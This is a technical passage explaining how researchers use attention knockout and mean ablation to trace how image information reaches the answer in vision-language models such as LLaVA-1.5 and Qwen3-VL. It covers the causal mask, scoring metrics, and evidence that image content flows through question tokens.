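# Attention knockout tracing of image-to-text information transfer in vision-language models

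## How an image enters a language model and how it can reach the answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Given a photograph of a kitchen containing a red cup and the question "What colour is the cup?", it should answer "Red". To do so, information about the photograph must reach the part of the network that chooses the word. Researchers trace how it gets there with attention knockout, in which they disable chosen connections inside the model and measure how much worse the answer gets. The model's architecture determines which connections they can disable.

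### From pixels to a single sequence

Most of the open models that researchers have traced in this way have three parts. An image encoder, itself a neural network, divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. An adapter, usually a small two-layer network, converts these into vectors that the language model can take as input. The language model does the remaining processing. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that the language model contains more than 95% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model often used in this research.

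In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 from an encoder of the CLIP family (OpenAI's networks for matching pictures with captions), a two-layer adapter, and Vicuna, a chat model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The encoder divides a picture of 336 × 336 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes a grid of 24 × 24, or 576 patches. The adapter outputs 576 vectors, which are the image tokens. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a paper on discarding surplus image tokens, gives the same patch count.

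Text takes a simpler way in. The language model has a table with one fixed vector for every word or piece of a word, and it looks the question up there. Image tokens have no entry in that table. Neo and colleagues describe them as "soft prompts", vectors that stand where words would stand without matching any word. The model then sets both kinds end to end:

$$X = [v_1, \dots, v_{576}, t_1, \dots, t_M]$$

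where the $v$'s are image tokens and the $t$'s are text. From here on the same weights process every vector in the row. How little the language model itself needs to change for this to work is clear from an experiment by Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They took a 743-billion-parameter language model without any vision, froze it, froze an encoder, and trained only a 50-million-parameter adapter between the two, so that the language model received patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings". On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, it scored 56.8%, against 42.3% when it had to answer without seeing them.

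Before the language model runs, every patch in the encoder can draw on every other patch, so the vector for a patch of table beside the cup may contain some information about the cup. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* that a few background tokens contribute to the answer along with some of the tokens that cover the object. "The image tokens of the cup" is therefore a label for a region of the picture, and information about the cup's colour may not be confined to those tokens.

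### What a layer does

The language model works through the sequence in layers, 32 of them in LLaVA-1.5 7B. A position is a place in the sequence. At each position the model keeps one vector, the hidden state, and every layer revises it. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the revision at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

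$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

In this residual update, the layer adds the outputs of attention, $a$, and a feed-forward block, $f$, to the old hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that whatever a layer adds persists unless a later layer deletes it. If layer 10 writes "red" into some position, layer 25 may still be able to read it there.

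The feed-forward block takes the vector at one position, passes it through two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and adds the result back to that vector. It can transform information already at that position but cannot bring in information from other positions.

Attention does the fetching. Each layer has a number of attention heads that run in parallel. Within a head, position $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, and every position $j$ produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ (not to be confused with the image tokens above), all by multiplying hidden states from the layer below with learned matrices. The match between query and key sets a weight:

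$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then forms the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and a further matrix maps that sum back into the hidden state at $i$. Saying that position $i$ "reads from" position $j$ is shorthand for this sum, and an attention edge is the connection that makes it possible in a given layer. The weights alone are a poor guide to what affects the answer. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the positions a head reads from and the content it moves, and Kim and colleagues found that a head's contribution to the answer does not necessarily follow how much it attends to the image. This is one reason to intervene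 on edges instead of only inspecting their weights.

Attention is the only part of the language model that links positions. The residual addition, the feed-forward block and the final conversion to a word each handle one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues consider the limiting case of a transformer with no layers, which can only guess the next token from the present one. If every edge by which a text position reads from an image token were removed from every layer of LLaVA-1.5, the model would give the same answer to a question whatever the photograph showed. Its first answer word depends only on the hidden state at the last position after the last layer. The model multiplies that vector by an output matrix to get a probability for every word in the vocabulary, so the vector must already contain the cup's colour.

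In LLaVA-1.5 the image enters once, before the first language-model layer, but some newer models feed it in repeatedly. Qwen3-VL has the same three parts as LLaVA-1.5, and its adapter merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into a single image token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, a scheme that goes back to an earlier model called DeepStack. These features are added only at the image tokens' positions, so their content still has to reach the text by attention. The architecture alone doesn't show which entry the answer depends on. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recolouring an object from red to blue at one entry and leaving it red at the others. In Qwen3-VL-8B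 and 32B, recolouring at the input turned 65–74% of the answers blue, and recolouring at the later entries turned none. In the original DeepStack model, the later entries turned 63% and the input only 5%. For colour questions, then, Qwen3-VL behaves much like LLaVA-1.5, with the answer depending mainly on the image features that enter at the input.

### Why the image can inform the question and not the reverse

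The term $M_{ij}$ in the attention formula is the causal mask. It adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Language models have this mask because they are trained to predict the next word without access to it. In a vision-language model, the mask also means that when the image comes before the question, the question tokens can attend to the image tokens but not the reverse.

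In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured how the position of the question affects the hidden states of the image tokens. They compared these states with those for the image shown alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. When the question came after the image, the similarity averaged 0.91, and they attribute the remaining gap to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede everything. When the question came first, the similarity averaged 0.86 and fell to 0.62 for the most affected patches. Putting the question first also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on a visual question benchmark by 8.1 points, even though the model could then use the question while processing the image. Most model cards recommend putting the image first, and the tracing studies generally do so.

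With that order, the image tokens have the same states whether the user asks about the cup's colour or the number of chairs. The model must therefore pick out the cup and its colour from the rest of the picture at positions after the image. Similarly, in "What colour is the cup?", the state at "colour" cannot depend on the later word "cup", so the model can select the colour of that particular object only at "cup", the question mark and later positions.

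Some models don't fully follow the one-way rule. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial exception in Google's Gemma 3, where image tokens attend to one another in both directions but still cannot attend to a question that follows. Five of every six layers in Gemma 3 also limit attention to nearby positions, which removes some edges if the prompt is long. *PaliGemma* (2024) uses full attention over the image and prompt together, so image tokens can also attend to the question. In the design described in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), image tokens never join the text sequence, and the text attends to them only through 12 separate cross-attention layers out of 48. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) also distinguishes "native" models, which learn vision and language together in one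 network instead of attaching a ready-made encoder. What follows assumes the common design, with one sequence, the image first, and a causal mask.

### The routes open to "red"

In the kitchen photograph, a red cup about 70 pixels wide and 70 high covers about 25 of the 576 patches that LLaVA-1.5 uses. In the format that Kim and colleagues give, the prompt begins with a marker for the user's turn, followed by the image tokens, the question, a request to answer in a single word, the word "ASSISTANT" and a colon. "ASSISTANT" and the colon belong to the chat template, the fixed text around every exchange. The colon is also the last position, where the model predicts the first word of the answer, so studies usually treat it separately from the other template tokens.

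The request for a single word matters because it makes the last position produce the answer itself. Liu and colleagues give the example of a man in a yellow shirt. When asked only for the shirt's colour, the model begins "The man is wearing", so the last position doesn't have to produce the colour. When also asked for a single word, the model answers "Yellow."

Text in front of the image cannot carry any of its content, because the mask keeps it from reading the image. That leaves these ways for "red" to travel:

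- The last position can read the cup's image tokens itself. This is the direct route, and a single attention edge is enough for it.
- A question token, say "cup" or the question mark, can read the image tokens in one layer, and the last position can read that question token in a later one. This is the text-mediated route.
- The template tokens of "ASSISTANT" can take the content up in the same way and hold it for the colon.
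- Another image token can pick up the colour first, and any of the positions above can then read it there. LLaVA-1.5 lays the patches out row by row, so the mask allows this only for patches further right in the same row or in a lower row.

These routes can combine. Content may go from one image token to another, then to "cup", then to "ASSISTANT", and then to the colon. Since content can only move forward in the sequence, and each of the three intermediate stops can be used or skipped, this prompt has eight kinds of path. Some models add another stop. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qwen3-VL and InternVL put a special marker between the image and the question, and this marker can also attend to every image token.

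Information from a given image token can reach the last position directly through any of the 32 layers. It can also pass through a given question token, which must attend to the image token in one layer before the last position attends to the question token in a later layer. There are 496 ways to choose these two layers. Several routes can carry the same information at once, because several positions can hold information about the colour and the last position can read it from all of them.

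Image information has more routes to the answer when the answer is longer than one word. Each word the model writes joins the sequence as a new position, which can attend to the image tokens like any other position, so a paragraph describing the kitchen adds a route with every word.

The model can also answer "red" by guessing, without using any content from the image. Studies of this kind therefore test the model without the image too. In Salazar and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-4B answered every question about simple coloured shapes correctly, but when they removed the image its accuracy fell to about 25%, which is chance level with four possible answers. In that setting, at least, the content must have come from the image.

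The architecture permits all of these routes, so experiments are needed to establish which of them carries the content and at which layers. Researchers have defended four views: that the content passes through the question tokens, that it goes directly from the image to the last position, that the prompt holds a summary while the model retrieves details as it generates the answer, and that template tokens receive the content. If a model calls a red cup blue, an investigator who knows the route can tell whether to look for the fault in the image tokens or in a later transfer. The route also determines which repairs can work. Salazar and colleagues note that strengthening the last position's attention to the image affects only the direct route.

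## How attention knockout is carried out and scored

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) devised attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find out how a text-only language model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the word "Apple". The model has to combine a subject (Beats Music) with a relation (is owned by), and attention has to carry the necessary information from those words to the last position, "by". Geva and colleagues disabled attention edges and looked for what went wrong in the model's output, much as geneticists disable a gene and look for what goes wrong in the organism.

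Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2, with 48 layers, and GPT-J, with 28, on about 1,200 sentences each, all of which the model completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to the subject, to all the other words, or to itself, in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right word by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and the effect came from earlier layers. The researchers concluded that the last position receives information about the relation first and the subject afterwards.

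They then let the last position read only one subject token. In GPT-2 the prediction usually survived if this was the subject's last token, "Music" in the example, and otherwise typically lost 50–100% of its probability. This is plausible because, under the causal mask, only the subject's last token can read all the others. They also decoded what attention was adding to the last position. In GPT-2 the top decoded word matched the final answer in at least one layer for 68% of the sentences, but for only 30% when the last position could not read the subject. In these models, then, a position in the middle of the prompt gathers information and the last position collects it from there. Researchers could now ask whether image content travels the same way.

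### The procedure

For the kitchen photograph and the question about the cup's colour, a knockout runs as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record its answer and the probability of that answer.
2. Choose the source positions (say, the 576 image tokens), the reading positions that will lose access to them (say, the colon at the end of the prompt) and the layers (say, 10 to 18).
3. In each of those layers, and in every head, add minus infinity to the attention score of each chosen pair of reader and source, before the softmax.
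4. Run the model again on the same input, with everything else as before.
5. Compare the answer, or its probability, with the normal run.
6. Repeat with other layers and other positions.

With these choices, step 3 closes 576 × 9 = 5,184 attention edges. In the notation of the attention formula, with readers $i$ as rows and sources $j$ as columns, head $h$ of layer $\ell$ now computes

$$A_{ij}^{\ell,h} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij} + B_{ij}^{\ell}\right), \qquad B_{ij}^{\ell} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in R,\ j \in S,\ \ell \in W \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

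where $M$ is the causal mask, $R$ the set of reading positions, $S$ the set of sources and $W$ the set of layers.

Index order can differ between formulas in the same paper, so it is worth checking in any paper on this subject. Zhang and colleagues write the causal mask with the reader first and the knockout with the source first. Taken literally, their knockout formula would stop image tokens from reading question tokens. This would change nothing when the image comes first, because the causal mask already blocks those connections. The large drops they measured show that their experiments blocked the intended direction. *Map the Flow* (2025), which applies the method to models that answer questions about videos, also writes the source first. The meaning of "source" varies too. Geva and colleagues use it for the reading position, while most later studies use it for the position being read.

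How a knockout result can be interpreted depends on which positions a study groups together. Geva and colleagues counted every word outside the subject as part of the relation. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall in several languages, repeated their test with a narrower list of words that express the relation and still found large drops, in layers 10–20. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which examines models that control robots, separates the words of the task from structural tokens such as "In:" and "Out:". For the kitchen prompt, a study must similarly decide whether "ASSISTANT" belongs to the question. If it is included, nobody can tell from a drop whether the model relied on image information reaching the question tokens or the template tokens.

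Researchers usually block every head at once because the transfer of information is spread across heads. When Kim and colleagues blocked attention to the image in one head of LLaVA-1.5 7B at a time, no head accounted for more than 5% of the difference in the answer's score in 80% of cases.

A knockout blocks attention edges but leaves the image tokens' hidden states unchanged, so every position outside the reading group can still read them. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, used this property in conversations with more than one question. They let the model process the image and a first exchange normally, stored the keys and values, and then blocked only the new question, or only the answer, from reading the image. Any information the earlier text had already taken from the image stayed available.

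### Where the lost attention goes

Suppose that in one head the colon gives 0.2 of its attention to the image tokens together, 0.5 to the question tokens and 0.3 to the template tokens. The knockout sets the image's share to zero, and because the weights must still sum to 1, the other shares grow to fill the gap:

$$(0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.3) \;\rightarrow\; \left(0,\ \tfrac{0.5}{0.8},\ \tfrac{0.3}{0.8}\right) = (0,\ 0.625,\ 0.375)$$

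This renormalisation means that the head does not fall silent. Let $u_{\text{img}}$, $u_{\text{q}}$ and $u_{\text{t}}$ stand for what the head reads on average from each group. Its output then changes by

$$0.2\,\left(0.625\,u_{\text{q}} + 0.375\,u_{\text{t}} - u_{\text{img}}\right)$$

so the head exchanges a portion of image for an equal portion of text. If the image had a share $a$ of the attention, every other weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$, which is 1.25 for a share of 0.2 and 10 for a share of 0.9. A knockout therefore disturbs a head more the more it attended to the image, whether or not that attention was useful.

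The arithmetic is exact only in the lowest blocked layer. By the next layer, the colon's hidden state and query have changed, so its attention to the text may also shift in other ways. Geva and colleagues mention a related method for text models that sets value vectors to zero, and they regard its blocking effect as the same. Setting the image tokens' value vectors to zero would also remove the image's contribution, but the text weights would stay at 0.5 and 0.3 and the head's output would shrink.

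### Choosing the layers

Blocking attention in a single layer locates the transfer most precisely, but the same information can still pass through a neighbouring layer, which Geva and colleagues call leakage. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the relation in one layer at a time made no significant difference, but blocking it in nine layers at once did. They suggest that the model processes the relation across several layers.

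Most studies therefore slide a window up the network, block all its layers together and plot the resulting drop in performance against the window's position. Zhang and colleagues used windows of nine layers. Neo and colleagues used fixed, overlapping ranges of about ten layers for LLaVA-1.5 and a sliding window of ten for a second model. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a model chooses among named options, moves a four-layer window up two layers at a time. If performance drops when a nine-layer window is centered on layer 10, this shows only that the blocked attention mattered somewhere in layers 6 to 14. Nine layers make up 19% of GPT-2 and 28% of LLaVA-1.5 7B, so windows of equal width are not equally precise across models.

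Zhang and colleagues repeated one set of tests with seven window widths between 1 and 15. The general pattern held, with larger drops for wider windows. But the two separate dips caused by blocking attention from the question tokens to the image gradually merged into one, so testing only the widest window could have made two transfers of information look like one.

Blocking every layer from $\ell$ upward shows by which layer the reading position has the image information it needs. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) did this in *What's in the Image?* with a 76-billion-parameter InternVL model that described photographs. Blocking from layer 40 upward hardly changed the descriptions, so the model did not need image access in those layers. Varying $\ell$ gives a cumulative curve. The difference between its values at $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ shows what image access in layer $\ell$ adds when all later layers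 are blocked, which may differ from what it adds when no layers are blocked.

Kaduri and colleagues also blocked every layer except 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network. This tests whether access in that band is enough, whereas a sliding window tests whether the model can do without a band when all the others are open. A band can be sufficient without being necessary if the model reads the same content repeatedly. Osaka and colleagues extended the method from layers to time by blocking the image from a chosen point in the written answer onward.

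Blocking all layers closes the chosen edges completely, but it doesn't show at which depth they matter. *VLA-Trace* uses it to measure the "global necessity" of a pathway. Information can still travel through positions outside the two groups. For example, if the colon cannot attend to the image in any layer, it can still attend to "cup", which can attend to the image. In models where image and text tokens attend to each other, investigators also have to block both directions, as *VLA-Trace* does for one robot model.

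### Turning damage into a number

For answers of a word or two, most studies follow the probability of the answer that the model gave in the normal run. Zhang and colleagues and *Map the Flow* define the relative probability change as

$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{normal}}} \times 100\%$$

If the probability of "Red" falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the score is (0.32 − 0.80) / 0.80 = −60%. A fall from 0.10 to 0.04 also scores −60%. The score measures the relative change in the word's probability, not the share of answers that went wrong. At 0.32, "Red" may still be the most likely word, in which case the user would see the same answer.

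The scale also stops at −100% but has no upper limit. A rise from 0.10 to 0.30 counts as +200%, so a few questions on which the knockout raises the answer's probability can distort an average. The scale also compresses changes near certainty. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 scores only −4%, although the odds in favour of the answer drop from 99:1 to 19:1. Kim and colleagues instead score logits, the raw numbers that the final softmax converts into probabilities.

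The score also uses the probability of one exact token, so a knockout that moves the model from "Red" to "red" counts as a loss even though the colour is still right. When an answer has several tokens, Zhang and colleagues measure the first, and they found similar results for the last.

A knockout can also be scored by its effect on accuracy, which is closer to what a user would notice. Osaka and colleagues define the knockout loss as accuracy without the knockout minus accuracy with it. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly without the knockout and 72 with it, the loss is 18 percentage points. Neo and colleagues report relative accuracy, which divides accuracy with the knockout by accuracy without it. The same result would be 72/90 = 0.80, where 1 means no effect and 0 means every answer is wrong. The two runs must differ only in the knockout under test. When Osaka and colleagues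 block the answer's access in a run where the question's access is already blocked, they also block the question's access in the baseline run.

Which questions are used affects what these scores can show. Geva and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues analysed only questions that the model already answered correctly. This makes damage easy to see, but accuracy can only fall, and the results may not hold for questions the model gets wrong. Osaka and colleagues include questions the model gets wrong before knockout, so they can also find a negative loss, which means that blocking the image helped.

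Free text needs another measure, because a model can describe the same picture in many ways. Kaduri and colleagues gave a language model two descriptions, one from the normal run and one from the knockout, and asked it to list and match the objects in them. From the counts they computed an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of objects in both descriptions, $FN$ is the number that the knockout removed, and $FP$ is the number that it added. In one of their examples, the normal description mentioned a pigeon, a bagel and a plastic spoon, and the altered one mentioned only the pigeon. That gives 2 / (2 + 0 + 2) = 0.5.

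Human annotators agreed with 95% of the judging model's decisions about objects. However, the score measures agreement with the vision-language model's normal description, not with the photograph, so an object that the model invents both with and without blocking counts as correct. Even when blocking made almost no difference, the average score was only about 0.8, mainly because the judge was inconsistent about what counts as an object. The practical ceiling is therefore about 0.8, and a score of 0.75 indicates very little damage.

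The judge was also told to ignore attributes, so the score might not reflect a change such as a red cup turning blue. However, the judge did not always follow this instruction. It counted a white cap that became black as one object lost and another invented.

### What follows from a drop

A clear drop supports the limited causal claim that the answer depended on those edges in those layers when the rest of the model ran as usual. Geva and colleagues point out that if blocking an edge still causes a drop when content can leak past it, the edge was critical.

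However, the drop does not show what information was blocked or where it went next. Blocking "cup" from attending to the image might remove the cup's colour, its location or some general information about the scene. Suppose that blocking the question tokens from the image causes a 50% drop, and blocking the last position from the question tokens causes a 30% drop. These two results do not establish that the colour passes from the image to the question tokens and then to the last position. The question tokens also supply the last position with what the user asked, so blocking them would cause a drop even if the colour arrived another way.

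Some of the damage may come from the intervention itself, so *Deneb-Vritra* compares each knockout with controls that block other kinds of edges in the same layers. For example, Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking the last position from attending to the first token did substantial damage whichever word was there. When they left that token readable, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, a steady drop of about 20% from blocking the relation in layers 5–20 shrank to less than 5%. The main peaks stayed in place, so the order of events was more robust than the size of the effects.

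Zhang and colleagues made a similar check on image tokens with unusually large vectors, which other research suggests hold information about the whole picture. Each image had about three of these among its 576 tokens. Leaving them out of the blocked groups did not change the results.

The absence of a drop is harder to interpret. Suppose that "cup" and the question mark both hold the colour. Blocking the colon's attention to only one of them causes no drop, while blocking its attention to both causes a 100% drop. If instead the colour can reach the colon only from the image through "cup", blocking either step causes a 100% drop. The drops for different edges therefore need not add up to 100%, and they do not measure what share of the information each edge carries.

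When Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the answer position from reading the question, accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532. The tokens between the question and the answer had already copied some of the question's content, and the answer position could read it there. The researchers conclude that a knockout measures what a direct read adds to the information arriving through intermediate tokens.

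Osaka and colleagues similarly conclude that a knockout loss of zero "does not show that the image information is absent or unused". Some answers may improve while others get worse, and other pathways may compensate. The knockout itself may trigger this compensation, as in self-repair, so Salazar and colleagues base most of their analysis on causal patching.

### Minus infinity or an average image

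Kim and colleagues object to blocking attention with minus infinity because it is equivalent to setting the image's contribution to zero, an arbitrary value that does not reflect what image tokens normally contribute. Some of the damage may then come from putting the model in an unnatural state rather than from losing the picture's content.

They use mean ablation instead. They ran the model on 100 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and averaged the keys and values of the image tokens in every head. They then put these averages in place of the keys and values of the picture under test,

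$$K_{\text{img}} \leftarrow \bar{K}_{\text{img}}, \qquad V_{\text{img}} \leftarrow \bar{V}_{\text{img}}$$

and recomputed the attention. In the earlier example, the image might keep roughly its 0.2 of the colon's attention, but the colon would now read an average of 100 photographs. The cup's redness would be gone, while anything that the photographs have in common would remain.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, distinguishes zero ablation from mean ablation by splitting a head's output into $\mu$, its average over a set of reference inputs, and $\delta(x)$, the deviation from that average for the present input. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The study therefore treats a large effect of zeroing only as evidence that the model needs the head "under complete removal".

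Other work on text models gives reasons to prefer averages to zeros. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zeroing can take a model far from its usual range of activations. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components read from and write to the same hidden states, so zeroing a component unrelated to the task can disrupt later ones that the task depends on. Its experiments cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, and had to keep more components to maintain performance when they used zeroing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zeroing for its main experiments and repeated them with averages as a check.

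*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares zeros and averages with two other substitutes: values taken from another input, and a constant chosen to minimize the model's error.

However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that substituting averages did significantly more damage than zeroing in convolutional networks, an older design for classifying images. This may be because an average of many vectors need not resemble any vector the network produces. If the vectors point in different directions, their average is also shorter than they typically are.

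Mean ablation can also be insensitive. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, its practical versions often barely distinguished between groups of heads. The choice of reference images also matters, because an average over kitchen images would preserve more about a kitchen than an average over all of COCO.

Most of these warnings concern zeroing a component's entire output, which is harsher than attention knockout. After a knockout, a head still produces a weighted average of real value vectors from the positions it can still read. The result should be more unnatural the more attention the knockout redirects. If the image had 2% of a head's attention, the other weights hardly change, but if it had 90%, they grow tenfold. In the LLaVA models, Kim and colleagues found heads in the early layers that attend strongly to the image but contribute little to the answer. Drops measured in those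 layers by setting attention scores to minus infinity therefore most need a second test with averages.

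## The view that image content passes through the question tokens

On the text-mediated route, "red" reaches the colon through a question token such as "cup". Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed case for this view. They also divided the transfer from image to question into two stages: in the lowest layers, the question tokens take in general content from the whole image, and some layers later they take in details of the objects the question mentions.

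### The models and the questions

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models: the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, and two later models from the same family, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B and Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B. All four use the same image encoder. The first three pair it with the language model Vicuna, and the fourth with the newer Llama 3. LLaVA-v1.6 and Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT also cut the picture into a grid and encode each piece separately, which produces more image tokens. The main results come from LLaVA-1.5 13B, which has 40 layers. The study's figures given below are for this model unless another is named.

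The questions come from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs whose objects have annotated outlines. GQA sorts its questions into 15 groups. Zhang and colleagues used six of these groups, averaging about 920 questions each.

| Type | Questions | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | 1,000 | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | Wood |
| ChooseCat | 1,000 | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | Bed |
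| ChooseRel | 964 | Is the door to the left or right of the bed? | Right |
| CompareAttr | 570 | What is common to the bike and the dog? | Color |
| LogicalObj | 991 | Are there either women or men that are running? | No |
| QueryAttr | 1,000 | In which part of the image is the dog? | Left |

The selection favours questions that the model answers well. LLaVA-1.5 13B scores only 52.8% on GQA's open questions about relations, and that group is not among the six. Zhang and colleagues took a single subtype that the model handles well from each of two groups with scores near 71%. For QueryAttr, this subtype asks where something is in the picture. "What colour is the cup?" belongs to the same GQA group but not to that subtype, so the nearest question in the test would be "Is the cup red or blue?" That question already contains the answer, as do all the questions of the three Choose types.

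### Blocking each step

The prompt consists of the image, the question and "Assistant:", with the colon as the last position. Zhang and colleagues first blocked parts of the colon's attention, nine layers at a time. Blocking its attention to itself made almost no difference, though the residual connection still carries its old hidden state forward. Blocking its attention to the image had little effect on five of the six question types and slightly lowered the answer's probability on QueryAttr. Blocking its attention to the question lowered that probability on all six types, mainly in the middle layers. The drop reached about 30% on ChooseAttr and stayed below 10% on LogicalObj.

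They then left the colon's attention intact and blocked the question tokens from attending to the image. The answer's probability fell in two separate ranges of layers. Blocking windows at layers 0–4 lowered it by about 60% on average across the six types. Blocking windows near layer 10 lowered it by about 21% on average on ChooseAttr, ChooseCat, ChooseRel and QueryAttr, and by less on the other two.

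Image content must reach the colon, and these results suggest that it does so through the question tokens. Blocking the colon's attention to the image has little effect on the answer, but blocking the question tokens' attention to the image has a substantial effect. The order of the layers also fits this view, since the colon depends on the question mostly in later layers than those where the question tokens depend on the image.

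Blocking attention in a nine-layer window leaves 31 other layers in which the colon can take in image information, which may make up for the loss. Neo and colleagues argue that the last position does take information directly from the image tokens. The design also has no separate group for the template word "Assistant", so the experiments don't show how much information that word passes on. Salazar and colleagues object more generally that a knockout measures degradation, not whether the model normally uses the pathway.

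### General content first, details second

To find out what image information reaches the question tokens at each of the two dips, Zhang and colleagues used GQA's object outlines to separate the image tokens for objects mentioned in the question from those for the rest of the picture. They then blocked the question tokens from attending to one group at a time.

Blocking the patches outside the relevant objects caused most of the early dip, while blocking the object patches caused most of the later one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question tokens first build a general representation of the scene and then take in details of the relevant objects. In the kitchen photograph example, the token "cup" would first receive something like "a kitchen with a table and chairs" and then, around layer 10, the color red.

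The evidence for the second half of this account is stronger than for the first. The cup covers about 25 of the 576 patches, and the other group contains the remaining 551. Blocking the larger group removes much more of what a head can attend to, and could do more damage for that reason alone. In the later dip, however, blocking the smaller group does more damage, which is hard to explain unless the object patches hold something the answer needs. Even so, the split is not clean, because the encoder may already have spread some of the cup's colour to patches of the table.

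The image also leaves a lasting trace in the question tokens. Zhang and colleagues decoded the final-layer state of every question token into its ten likeliest words, with and without a knockout, and compared the two sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both sets together:

$$J(W_1, W_2) = \frac{|W_1 \cap W_2|}{|W_1 \cup W_2|}$$

On ChooseAttr, blocking attention from the question tokens to the image in the lower layers sharply reduced this similarity. The states at those positions therefore depend on the image, but this doesn't show that the image-dependent part reaches the colon.

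Zhang and colleagues used the same measure to test the two parts of a layer separately. They set the output of either the attention or the feed-forward blocks to zero at the question tokens, in nine consecutive layers. When those layers started from the first, zeroing the feed-forward blocks lowered the similarity by about 90%, and zeroing attention lowered it by about 60%. So attention brings the image content in, but the feed-forward blocks appear to play a large part in turning it into something word-like.

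### Which words receive the content

On ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, the colon depends mainly on the two options at the end of the question, and blocking the remaining words has little effect. Blocking the correct option lowers the answer's probability, while blocking the wrong one raises it.

This result alone could be explained by the text, because blocking the colon from attending to "metal" removes the competitor to "wood" whatever the photograph shows. A second result is harder to explain that way. In the later dip, blocking the correct option from attending to the image does much more damage than blocking the wrong option. The "wood" position apparently takes in image content that the "metal" position does not, and this could be how the model marks the right choice. The options also attend to the rest of the question, in layers below those where the colon attends to the options, so the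 "wood" position can combine the candidate word, the request and the visual evidence before the colon attends to it.

*From Vision to Language* (2026) describes a similar pattern for videos, in a test with two candidate captions, one true and one false. Blocking access to the video had the most effect at the nouns, verbs and prepositions that differed between the captions. Qwen2.5-VL showed the largest drops of the models tested.

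The result differs on ChooseRel, where the options come in the middle of the question ("to the left or right of the bed") and blocking the correct one has little effect. Most of the image content goes to other words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an option in the middle cannot take in information from the whole question, because the causal mask hides the words that follow it. On CompareAttr, LogicalObj and QueryAttr, the colon depends less on the names of the objects than on the remaining words.

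This result is mixed for the text-mediated route. It offers a believable mechanism for questions that present a choice: the image content attaches to the matching word. But the same mechanism cannot work for "What colour is the cup?", because the question does not contain the word "red". The colour would have to be stored in the state of a word that means something else. QueryAttr, one of the two question types with an open answer, is also the one with a small direct effect from the image.

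### When the answer appears at the last position

Zhang and colleagues checked the timing by applying the logit lens at the colon, layer by layer. The logit lens decodes a hidden state from a middle layer with the model's output matrix to show which word is already most likely at that layer.

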